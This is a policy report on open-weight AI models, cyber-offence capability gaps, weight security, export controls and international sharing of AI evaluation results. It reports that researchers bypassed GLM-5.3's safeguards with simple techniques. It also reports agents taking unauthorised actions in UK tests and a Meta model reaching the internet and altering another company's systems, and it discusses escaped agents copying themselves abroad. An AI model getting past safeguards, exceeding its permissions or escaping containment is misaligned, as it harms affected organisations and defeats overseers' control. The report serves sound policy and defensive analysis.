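- Somebody can use the time gained to reduce the danger.

### Do the weights give a dangerous ability?

Open-weight models can help attackers build cyberattacks. The best evidence comes from GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in August 2026, because anyone can test it without a developer's filters. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave the model security fixes that Mozilla had published for Firefox but hadn't yet sent to users. GLM-5.3 worked out the underlying flaws and built working attacks on six recent Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each. An attacker could have used them to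 steal passwords from people who simply loaded a web page.

The security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the model completed three of them at least once and didn't refuse any of the offensive tasks. Such simulations can be easier than real attacks. For example, the British government's simulated networks have no defenders on duty and no penalty for setting off an alarm. So the results are better evidence of the danger to a small, badly defended company than to a large bank.

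An attacker may need only an account to misuse a closed model, unless the service's monitoring and safeguards prevent it. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026), Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests, using simple techniques that never worked against Anthropic's safeguarded models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM's developer, Z.ai, but others have found similar weaknesses. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the nonprofit SaferAI found that the previous version, GLM-5.2, refused none of SaferAI's offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks.

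Restricting access to the weights is most useful when the developer's own service has good safeguards. If attackers can easily get past those safeguards, they have little reason to steal the weights.

### How far behind are rivals?

Most estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones are based on when a closed model first reached a leading open model's score. Raschka (2026) used this method in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, with an index that puts models from different years on one scale. On December 3, 2026, the best open model was Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323, which Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier. The leading closed model, Fable 5.2, scored 368.

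Estimates like this grow by a day every day until a better open model appears. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4. An average over several releases is more stable. The research group Epoch AI found that the best open models had trailed by an average of four months since January 2026 on its general index. That gap is about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag at about 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks models can complete.

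The gap seems to be somewhat larger in cybersecurity. In October, Lee and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* placed GLM-5.3 on a cyber-only version of Epoch's index. GLM-5.3 scored as high as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models from four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks, it got about as far as a model almost seven months older. The gap had narrowed from the six to ten months the institute had measured for open models released during most of 2025.

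| Source | What it compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, general ability | 93 days |
| Raschka | Amazon's Ergo, general ability | 177 days |
| Epoch AI | Best open models of early 2026, general ability | 4 months on average |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks completed | About 4.4 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3, cyber | 6 to 7 months |
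| NIST, quoted by AsiaOne | GLM-5.3, cyber | About 4 months |

These figures probably understate the lead of the best American models. Raschka counts only closed models that the public can use, and points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models. A government would most want to protect those unreleased models.

Leaked test questions may also make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models trailed by four to six months on the public ones and eight to ten months on the private ones. Irregular saw a possible reason for this when GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory after testers had told it not to.

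A lead in the most dangerous abilities can also disappear quickly. In July, UK AISI / CAISI tested whether Kimi K3 could attack the software that runs web code inside the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 gained full control in none of the 41 tasks, while the strongest closed models did so in 20 on average. Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 a few weeks later, and Anthropic found on a different test that it produced working attacks in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos. Anthropic had announced the first version of Mythos only about five months before.

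Open models also show only what rivals have chosen to publish. In a July statement for Anthropic, chief executive Dario Amodei warned that the most dangerous Chinese model might be one that a developer trains in secret and gives only to the army. The published gaps are a fair guide to what a criminal can download, but they may overstate how far behind a hostile government is.

### Can a developer keep its weights secret?

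#### Theft

Secrecy law and export controls bind an AI company and its staff, but they don't physically protect its servers from spies, who will ignore licensing rules. In a 2024 report on securing model weights, RAND identified 38 ways to steal them and proposed five security levels, each defined by the attackers it should stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Skilled individual hackers and small groups |
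| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable governments |
| 5 | Those governments' highest-priority operations |

Much of the advice on securing weights is straightforward, such as keeping few copies, limiting who has access, and watching for insider threats. Stronger protection includes a physical limit on how fast data can leave the system. GLM-5.2, for example, is 1.51 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*). Copying a model of that size through a connection limited to one megabyte per second would take a thief more than 17 days, and the company might notice in that time.

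RAND judged in 2024 that companies couldn't yet reach the fifth level and would need help from national security agencies to do so. The White House's June 2026 memorandum offers some of this help to willing companies. No developer seems to have shown publicly that it meets the fifth level. The levels aren't law, although regulators' demands sometimes resemble them. For example, the EU's Code of Practice tells every developer to plan for outside attackers and insiders who correspond roughly to the third level.

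It is safest to assume that a leading foreign intelligence service could steal a frontier model if it made this a top priority. Secrecy therefore probably works better against criminals and weaker states than against the governments that worry American officials most.

#### Copying through outputs

A rival can also copy many of a model's abilities without stealing the weights, by training another model on its answers (distillation). The copy has different weights, so controls on the original weights don't cover it.

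Amodei says distillation takes far less computing power than training a model from scratch, and can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of American ones, though not level with them. If this is right, distillation may largely explain why the gap is so small. His company, Anthropic, has an interest in blaming copying, since the other explanation would be that its competitors are nearly as good as it is.

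There is little public evidence about particular models. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Graphistry thought GLM-5.2 might be an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Z.ai didn't respond to Axios. Two models can give similar answers for innocent reasons, for example because both developers trained on web pages full of earlier AI text.

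Developers can make distillation harder by checking who their customers are and blocking accounts that send suspicious numbers of questions, but they can't stop it completely while they sell answers to the public. Keeping the weights of a popular model secret protects its safeguards fairly well but its abilities much less. To protect the abilities, a company has to limit who can use the model, as Anthropic did with Mythos.

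### Is a few months enough time?

Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gave defenders early access to Mythos, is the best evidence that a short lead can be useful. Fasano and colleagues report that before GLM-5.3 appeared, the project's partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Even if many were minor, defenders would much rather find them before attackers do.

But defenders also have to fix the flaws and get the fixes to users. The Firefox experiment is worrying because GLM-5.3 derived its attacks from the fixes. Once Mozilla had published the repaired code, the model could work backwards to the flaw while users were still waiting for the update. If defenders use a head start to publish thousands of fixes, they may also help attackers find those flaws, unless updates reach users much faster. A hospital that takes months to update its machines may get little benefit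 from the head start.

Anthropic created this head start by limiting its own release, without any secrecy law or export order. The Commerce Department's June order hindered it by cutting off Glasswing partners' access to the newest version, Mythos 5, for about two weeks, though they could presumably still use the earlier Mythos Preview.

Restrictions on closed models are useful only for a short time because open models are close behind, as Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* points out. The piece goes too far in arguing that restrictions no longer matter, since a few months were enough to find thousands of flaws. A government that imposes a restriction should therefore know beforehand how defenders will use the time it provides.

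A four-month lead would help much less in biology. Amodei fears that a capable model could quickly help somebody weaponise a virus, while preparing a defence would take years, even with an effort like the American programme that sped up COVID-19 vaccines. If he is right, it is more important to keep such a model's weights from ever becoming public, because defenders could not realistically catch up afterwards.

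### How did the market react to the June shutdown?

The Commerce Department sent its order to Anthropic on June 12, 2026. The next day, Z.ai offered GLM-5.2 to subscribers of its coding service, and on June 16 it published the weights under a licence that lets people use and modify them with few restrictions. In the launch post, quoted in The Context's *GLM-5.2 Goes Fully Open* (2026), Z.ai's founder, Jie Tang, called the sudden restriction of certain frontier models "deeply regrettable" and wrote that "science should be global".

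Others made similar offers. In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI*, Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) describe an open model that Rio de Janeiro's city government built on Alibaba's Qwen, and a model that the Japanese company Sakana advertised as free from the risk of export controls. They write that none of this was a coincidence.

They are probably right about the advertising but not about the models. A model with 753 billion parameters takes a long time to train, so GLM-5.2 must have been nearly ready before the order. Interconnects' *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents* describes it as the successor to an already popular model and reports that enthusiasm grew slowly after the launch. The order may have changed the launch date, and it gave Z.ai a strong sales pitch.

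#### What the usage figures show

Graylin and Rosenwasser cite figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many different models. Chinese open-weight models handled less than 2% of its traffic in late 2024 and about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. The increase is huge, but it isn't good evidence about the June order, for several reasons:

- The figures aren't split into before and after June 12, and they cover a period that began about 18 months before the order.
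- OpenRouter's customers can switch models easily. A bank with a direct contract with OpenAI or Anthropic doesn't appear in the figures.
- They count tokens, not money, so a cheap model that people use for bulk work looks more important than it is.
- Chinese models had other attractions, especially price. On tasks that both models always solved, UK AISI put the cost per task at $6.12 for GLM-5.2 and $15.17 for Claude Opus 4.6.

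Fable 5 had also been available for only three days when Anthropic switched it off, and the company's older models kept working. A few customers had already built products on Fable 5, but there can't have been enough of them to affect the whole market.

A better test would compare customers outside the United States, who had the most reason to fear another order, with similar American customers. If the foreign customers moved to Chinese models faster than the American ones after June 12, and stayed there after Fable returned on July 1, the order was probably part of the reason. Nobody seems to have published this comparison.

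The order may have damaged trust more than immediate sales. Graylin and Rosenwasser note that even Palantir, an American defence contractor, advised its customers to use open-weight models so that they could control their own fate. A government choosing an AI supplier for the next ten years has good reason to consider that Washington once cut off a model overnight, even if its usage didn't change that month.

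Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that attempts to deny China technology may have sped up its progress. They point out that its gap with the United States narrowed during three years of American chip controls. Amodei wants stricter controls because he thinks China needs American chips to build more powerful models than the United States. The narrowing gap doesn't settle the disagreement, because nobody knows how large the gap would have been without the controls.

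### Why do the rules exempt open weights?

American export controls generally don't apply to published information, so they usually don't cover models with published weights, which are the hardest to control. Anthropic could switch off Fable when the government demanded it, but Z.ai couldn't do the same with GLM-5.2, whose weights are public.

Exempting open weights from restrictions can encourage open release, which is the riskier kind. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* made this criticism of the January 2025 rule on weights. The Commerce Department had exempted open weights because it judged that their benefits outweighed the risks at the time, when the best open models were much less capable than today's.

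If the exemption ended, American developers such as Amazon would need a licence to publish weights, but anyone could still download Chinese ones. On Raschka's figures, the best American open model is about three months behind the best Chinese one, so the stronger models would remain available.

A Brookings article calls policies that hinder American open-weight developers the greatest single potential threat to American leadership in AI. That seems exaggerated, since the strongest American models are closed. But such policies would still burden domestic developers, and many of their customers would use Chinese models instead. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* similarly warns that fear of open models is giving China an advantage.

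A narrower rule could require a licence only for weights that are more capable than any already available to download. The January 2025 rule used the same idea to exempt weaker closed models. Today such a rule wouldn't affect Ergo, because Kimi K3.1 Pro is more capable. It would affect an American company that wanted to publish the world's most capable open hacking model, which is the case that matters most. But American companies might never lead in open models, since they would need permission to publish a more capable one. The rule would also face a free-speech challenge.

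### What should governments do about open models?

#### The American debate in 2026

In July 2026, reports that US officials might ban the use of Chinese open-weight models started a public argument. Technology companies defended open models in a letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The letter compared open models to open-source software, which now supports most of the internet and many American military systems.

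Amodei replied that Anthropic had never wanted a ban, and that banning American businesses from using Chinese models wouldn't stop criminals or foreign armies. He agreed that open weights strengthen competition and give customers more control, but disputed that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He wanted to settle that question by testing each dangerous ability. This is the right approach, because the answer may well differ between hacking and biology.

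According to Mozilla, Washington had debated a ban and decided against it by September. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* reports that the White House's unpublished testing framework lets companies volunteer closed models for review and explicitly doesn't restrict open models once they have been released. This wording leaves unclear whether a company should offer an open model for review before releasing it.

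A voluntary framework was unlikely to reach Chinese developers, who have little reason to seek the American government's approval. Axios reports that officials have also considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if the companies guarantee the models' security and accept liability for breaches. Other options are to put Chinese developers on the Entity List, which would restrict American dealings with them, or to advise against using their models.

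#### What would a ban look like?

*Where the Weight Lies* (Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers, 2026) examines what a ban on open-weight models would look like, whether anyone could implement it, and what it would mean for countries that want control over their own technology. A ban could take at least three forms, each of which would fail to cover someone important.

| Rule | Who would have to obey it | What it would miss |
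|---|---|---|
| No publication without a licence | Domestic developers | Foreign developers |
| No hosting of banned weights | Download sites and cloud companies within reach of the law | Foreign sites and existing copies |
| No business use | Law-abiding companies | Criminals and foreign governments |

A hosting ban would have some effect on amateurs, because most of them would have to rent powerful enough computers from a cloud company, which could refuse.

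*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, so export controls can work only at the right chokepoints. The evidence supports this, and the most promising places to act are the supply of advanced chips, the unreleased weights, and the moment before publication.

#### If China stops publishing

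The argument that Chinese models will always be available depends on Chinese government policy. CNAS (2026), in *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, interprets the government's October draft export controls as a potential shift away from its long support for open models. The draft would still leave open release mostly unrestricted, because it promises automatic licences for new open-source releases.

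If Beijing did stop those releases, other countries could keep the Chinese models they had already downloaded but wouldn't get better ones. Singapore, whose national model builds on Qwen, would eventually have to find another base. American open models would become much more important. An American licensing rule would also do more to limit dangerous abilities, since attackers couldn't download a better Chinese model. Officials should revisit the exemption if Chinese policy changes.

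#### Review before release

In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) opposes a general ban on open models but wants the government to test them before release, just as it tests closed ones. One of his examples is Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1. A testing company's mistake let the model reach the internet during a cybersecurity test, and it altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. MacCarthy argues that the new version should be tested at least as thoroughly, and if anything more so, because Meta won't be able to withdraw it once the weights are published.

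Critics reply that testing an open model's safeguards is pointless when users can remove them in minutes. MacCarthy answers that people can also strip the safeguards from closed models, through fine-tuning or distillation. This is a weak answer, because a closed model's developer can watch for both and block the accounts responsible. It would be better to test open models with their safeguards removed. Reviewers would learn what malicious users could do with the model, and the ease of removing safeguards would no longer be an objection to the review.

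Reviewers would also need the power to stop a release. Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), but the safeguards were still easy to bypass when the weights came out. MacCarthy wants to ban models that fail review and enforce the ban through cloud companies and download sites such as Hugging Face. He compares this to gun control, which reduces harm even though some criminals still get guns. The comparison is imperfect because anyone can copy a file for free, but making dangerous models harder to find and run would probably stop many less skilled attackers.

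Developers can also choose something between fully open and fully closed release. Özcan and colleagues recommend tiered release, along with investment in safeguards and in preparing society for what becomes public. A developer could, for instance, give the weights to vetted organisations first and publish them once defenders have had time to prepare.

Foreign developers remain the main difficulty. Amodei also wants mandatory tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and accepts that the tests would have to be global to work. He thinks China might agree to limited cooperation against AI-assisted biological weapons, which threaten it too. MacCarthy suggests making compliance with American safety rules a condition of selling in the American market. That might persuade a Chinese company that wants American customers, but not one that gives its weights away and has little to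 lose in that market. If China didn't join, an American review would mostly delay American models, so it should be quick and apply only to models that would add to what attackers can already download.

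## Can governments still share evaluation results across borders?

Governments can still share most evaluation methods and many unclassified scores. In 2026 the bigger problem was access, because a foreign institute that can't test a closed model has no results to share. In September the White House asked American developers to keep new models from Britain's testers until US officials had finished with them, though it reportedly reversed the request in October. Governments can share classified results only with close allies, and China isn't part of the main network for sharing evaluation work.

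### The network of AI institutes

The main group of governments working on AI evaluation is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists its ten members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. They founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. A year later, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, they dropped "safety" from the name and the United Kingdom became the coordinator.

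The new name fits the network, which mainly works to agree on how to test models. In July 2026 it met in Seoul as it completed its first guidance for outside evaluators, on topics such as choosing benchmarks, keeping results comparable and drawing out a model's full abilities. This work is useful, and governments can do it without revealing what they know about a particular model. The members also have national interests. CAISI (2026) wrote that it would use the discussions to "advocate for U.S. interests" as well as for good measurement.

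The network has also run joint tests. In the first, in 2024, American, British and Singaporean experts tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B for general knowledge, ability in several languages and a tendency to make things up. In a later exercise, members tested Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 in ten languages. Anyone could download all three models, so each institute could run its own copy without needing special access from the developer. The published lessons were largely about method, such as how a poor translation can distort a safety score.

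Exercises like these could continue under almost any secrecy rule. But governments learn little from them about the strongest closed models, which they worry about most.

### Joint tests by Britain and the United States

Britain and the United States have gone further. In 2024, their institutes signed an agreement to work together, and UK AISI lists two joint pre-release tests of American models later that year. They tested a Chinese model together in July 2026.

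| Date | Model | How the testers got it | What they published |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Early access from Anthropic | Methods and scores for biology, hacking, software development and safeguards |
| December 2024 | OpenAI's o1 | Early access from OpenAI | Methods and scores for biology, hacking and software development |
| July 2026 | Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 | After its launch, before the weights came out | Hacking scores and a finding about safeguards |

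In the 2024 tests, the two institutes shared their findings with each other and with the developer, then published a technical report. The report showed that o1 solved 45% of 40 public hacking challenges, compared with 35% for the best earlier model tested.

UK AISI and CAISI published their report on Kimi K3 a week after the model's launch. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the leading Chinese model. It also completed the institutes' simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. The institutes warned that their estimate of its overall hacking ability was rough because it was based on a single benchmark with 41 tasks.

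Six days earlier, CAISI's own report had scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on ExploitBench, not 24%. The two reports may have used different settings or counted partial success differently. The gap is small, but a government that received only the two scores could waste a lot of time wondering whether the model had changed.

### What does classification change?

Suppose the NSA tests a new American model on its classified cyber benchmark and wants to tell an ally the result. The United States would normally need an agreement with that government on protecting secrets. Anyone reading the result would need a security clearance and a reason to see it. The agency that produced the result would usually have to consent, and the ally couldn't pass it to a third country without American permission.

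These conditions favour the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Japan, South Korea, France and the EU also have agreements with the United States on protecting classified information, but these allow officials to share results without requiring them to. Even in Britain, a result might go to an intelligence agency and never reach most of the AI institute's staff, and Kenya's institute would probably get nothing.

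Executive Order 14409 does nothing to make sharing results across borders easier, because its provision on sharing assessments doesn't mention foreign governments. In Rosen and O’Brien's *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation*, their colleague Theo Bearman notes that the benchmarking is entirely internal to the government, with no apparent role for independent evaluators.

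Classification affects the existing channels differently:

- **The network:** Members can go on sharing methods and tests of open models. They can't discuss a classified result unless everyone in the room may see it.
- **UK AISI and CAISI:** They can continue unclassified joint tests. For anything classified, they need cleared staff and secure systems on both sides.
- **Developers and foreign institutes:** A private model isn't classified, so a developer can still offer it for testing unless an export order or some other restriction prevents this.

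An ally can also run its own tests. The results of British tests belong to Britain, so the United States can't classify them merely because the model is American. In May 2026 the British institute reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed the institute's 32-step network attack in six of ten attempts. The model was also the first to complete a harder simulation called Cooling Tower, succeeding in three of ten attempts (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

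The British institute also publishes safety findings. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reports that in 122 test runs in late July, the institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions by agents running on Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It found no resulting harm. CAISI had reportedly stopped publishing this sort of report on American models by then, so Americans had to learn of these findings from a foreign government.

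Britain doesn't publish everything either. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament in October 2025 that the institute had tested more than 30 models (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). In January he declined to give "a running commentary" on which ones (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

Intelligence agencies already partly solve this problem by writing less sensitive summaries of secret reports for wider audiences. The NSA could tell all ten network members that a new model can break into weakly defended networks without human help, without revealing the test tasks or the threshold. Hospitals in Kenya could then prepare for such attacks even though their government had never seen the full result.

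### Can American developers give models to foreign governments?

In October 2026, Conner asked whether the unpublished White House framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Nobody outside the process can check the text, but what happened to Britain and the EU that year partly answers the question.

#### Britain

When Anthropic announced Mythos in April, the British institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for safety testing, and it published its findings six days later (The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026)).

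In September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to the UK AI Security Institute. This was the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. An explanation emerged later that month, when *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them. A senior official said the aim was to secure American systems before partners got the models, and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out".

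*OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) connects the request to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies launched on September 22. British testers can buy access to a model once it is on sale, but without early access they lose the chance to find problems before the public gets it, and perhaps the use of a version without safeguards. They lost more with Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic offered it only to a set of American organisations.

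On October 11 the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its request, so developers could again give Britain early access. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) carried the story, but the White House, OpenAI and Anthropic hadn't commented. Conner's article appeared two days later, and the question he raised is still partly open. American officials apparently no longer object to early British testing, but the framework may contain an unpublished clause on foreign governments. The reported reversal also concerned only Britain, so it's unclear whether American officials would object to early testing by Japan or France.

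The executive order's 30-day window gives the United States a head start but doesn't forbid sharing afterwards. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes this head start and the June export order as part of a shift that takes decisions about access out of open politics.

A short head start is reasonable if officials use it to fix flaws in American networks, but it is a poor reason to stop Britain from testing at the same time. The British institute doesn't need a copy of the weights, and it has found problems that mattered to Americans too. Bearman points out that outside evaluators have struggled to reach firm conclusions in the short time developers give them. The two countries' teams would get more done before release if they tested in parallel than if one waited for the other.

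#### The European Union

The EU had to wait longer for Mythos. Anthropic planned to admit ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to Project Glasswing around the start of June (Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026)). The two sides then had to agree on terms, including how much access Anthropic would have to EU systems when European bodies used the model (heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*). This was a fair concern, because a request to check a European power grid for flaws could reveal a lot about the grid to an American company.

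The US export order of June 12 then interrupted the plan. Constantin (2026) reports in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* that Dragos and Cisco kept their access to Mythos Preview but ENISA was cut off. Commerce later lifted the order, and the Commission confirmed on September 10 that ENISA was testing Mythos 5.

| Model | British institute | ENISA |
|---|---|---|
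| Mythos Preview | Tested in April | Offered, then cut off in June |
| Mythos 5 | Tested by late July | Access confirmed in September |
| GPT-6 Astra | Tested before release | Access confirmed in September |
| Mythos 5.1 | No access before launch | No access as of September |

ENISA is allowed to use Mythos only for defence, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. It therefore acts mostly as a user looking for flaws in European systems, not as a regulator deciding whether the model is safe. ENISA doesn't seem to have published any test results.

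Until August 2026, the EU AI Office, which is the regulator, could only ask for access. Before then, a Commission spokesperson said the Office would use its new powers to obtain Mythos "if needed" (IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*). There is no public sign that it has done so. The Office may lack the staff to use such access fully, since Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that only 40 people there work on AI safety. The Commission plans to launch a secure testing platform at the end of 2026 and expand its capacity to evaluate cyber risks in 2027.

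The AI Act applies to models on the EU market, and Anthropic could argue that it never put Mythos there. But Fable 5 runs on the same underlying model and went on general sale, so the AI Office could probably demand Anthropic's test results for that model.

If the June order were repeated and the AI Office demanded access that Commerce had forbidden, Anthropic would now have to risk either a European fine or American export penalties. The same problem could arise with Britain if it made testing before release compulsory, which Narayan hasn't ruled out. The governments should settle this in advance, for example with a standing American licence that lets allied regulators test a model on the developer's servers.

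### Which results can institutes share?

In ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's AI institute recommends openness by default, with different levels of detail for the public, trusted governments and the developer. The public would learn a test's purpose, method and limits. Trusted governments could also learn how testers got past a model's safeguards, and the developer could get the full details to fix the problem.

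The institute considers it suitable to share this sensitive material with other members of the network. Thurnherr is more cautious and argues that the British and American institutes should withhold some categories of information from the network. Her caution makes sense for a transcript about a pathogen, since ten governments are harder to secure than two, but less sense for a general testing method that every institute needs.

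The law treats each kind of material differently:

| Material | From a US classified test | Under US export control | Under Chinese law | Under EU law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Cleared allies only | Free once published; some unpublished methods may need a licence | Usually free; some hacking tools may need a licence under the draft catalogue | Usually free |
| Headline scores | Cleared allies only, unless officials release them | Usually free | Usually free, but secret if officials classify them | Free if the developer publishes them; otherwise confidential |
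| Raw outputs | Cleared allies only | May need a licence if they contain controlled technology | Details of unpublished software flaws may go abroad only to the product's maker | May need a licence for weapons-related instructions; company reports stay confidential |

Methods are the easiest to share in every system and may also be the most useful. If Japan's institute knows how Britain ran a test, it can repeat the test on any model it can get and use the results without Britain's permission.

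Scores need a margin of error. The Canadian institute gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. On a different set of similar questions, its score could easily fall between 74% and 89%. A second model that gets 87 isn't clearly better, so a government that bans one and allows the other because of those scores is close to guessing.

Governments rarely need to send each other raw outputs, because another institute can check a sample on the first institute's premises or repeat the test itself. Urgent warnings are the exception. If a model finds a flaw in the software that runs water plants in several countries, those countries need enough detail to fix it.

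### What could the United States and China exchange?

The United States and China held formal talks on AI risks in Geneva in May 2024, but the talks produced no public arrangement for testing. NIST's list of CAISI's work through 2025 and 2026 includes joint tests with Britain but none with a Chinese institution. American and Chinese officials may have discussed testing privately, but there is no public record of an official exchange of results in those years.

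The American and Chinese governments already learn from each other's publications. Moonshot can read in the joint British and American report that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting cyberattacks, and American officials can read the risk tests that Chinese laboratories publish. These publications help, but they don't let either government ask questions or learn about the other's secret models.

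A formal exchange could begin with information that reveals very little about what either country's models can do:

- **How to test safeguards:** Both countries want to know whether a model will help a terrorist make a pathogen, and a testing procedure doesn't reveal how well any model performs.
- **How to investigate an incident:** Each could explain which logs a laboratory should keep and how to shut down an agent that has escaped from a test.
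- **Warnings:** If an agent copied itself onto servers abroad, its government could tell others how to recognise and remove it.

A country that warns others about an escaped agent reveals that its model can escape. But the affected countries might find the agent anyway, and without a warning they could mistake it for a deliberate attack. The 1986 convention on nuclear accidents, which China and the United States both joined, is a good precedent. It requires governments to report accidents whose radiation could cross a border, but lets them choose whether to report accidents involving nuclear weapons.

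Technology might eventually let governments share more. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that a good outside test must protect the evaluator's questions as well as the developer's model, and that current methods protect the evaluator especially poorly. One approach is to put the model and the questions in a sealed computing environment that releases only an agreed answer, such as whether the model refused every dangerous request. CAISI has a research agreement with OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds tools for this kind of work.

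Even with a perfect sealed test, the Chinese and US governments would each have to trust that the hardware had no backdoor and that the tested model was the one the other country actually used. It would therefore be sensible for allies to try sealed tests first.

#### The Manchester Compact

In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026), the UK Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a broader agreement on AI, called the "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses.

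The G20 is better than the network for some of this because China is a member. But detailed agreements are harder to reach there, since the G20 works by consensus and its declarations aren't legally binding. Kenya and Singapore belong to the network but not to the G20, so Britain would have to bring them in separately.

Disclosing incidents seems the most achievable part of the compact, since many governments will already have the information. President Trump's AI task force said on October 9 that American developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Straits Times. The EU already requires reports of serious incidents, and Chinese companies must tell their government about flaws in their products. These reports go to each developer's own regulators, so the compact would have to specify which ones governments share and how quickly.

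Governments will certainly demand an exception for national security. Britain should try to limit it to details such as the name of the model or how the agent escaped, so that a government would still have to warn other countries that the agent was on their networks.

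## How does protection affect safety research and outside review?

Export law can slow some safety tests, because an American laboratory may need a licence before it shows certain biological results to a foreign colleague. The evidence for this is mostly legal analysis rather than documented delays. The effects on outside review are better documented and so far come mainly from companies, not governments. In November 2026, for example, Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from an outside report on its research, citing commercial reasons.

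### Export law and biological tests

Between June and August 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI all disclosed that their models often surpassed human experts in knowledge of biology, according to Bloomfield and colleagues. AI companies test whether such a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Testers might ask short questions about pathogens, or have the model design a pathogen's genetic sequence and write a matching laboratory protocol. Sometimes they ask it to engineer a harmless organism as a stand-in for a dangerous one.

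A confidential transcript from such a test can count as controlled technology if, for example, it contains correct instructions for making ricin, a poison found in castor beans. This could be true even if the model learned everything from public sources, since it may have combined that information into something new.

The Commerce Department's rules cover civilian technology with military uses, and the State Department's stricter rules cover military technology.

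| | Commerce Department rules | State Department rules |
|---|---|---|
| What they cover | Confidential information on producing listed pathogens and toxins, such as Nipah virus or ricin | Technical data on biological agents designed or modified for military use |
| Canadian or British colleague | Often no licence | Authorisation almost always needed |
| Colleague from Singapore | Usually a licence | Authorisation almost always needed |
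| Time for a first licence | A month or more | A month or more |

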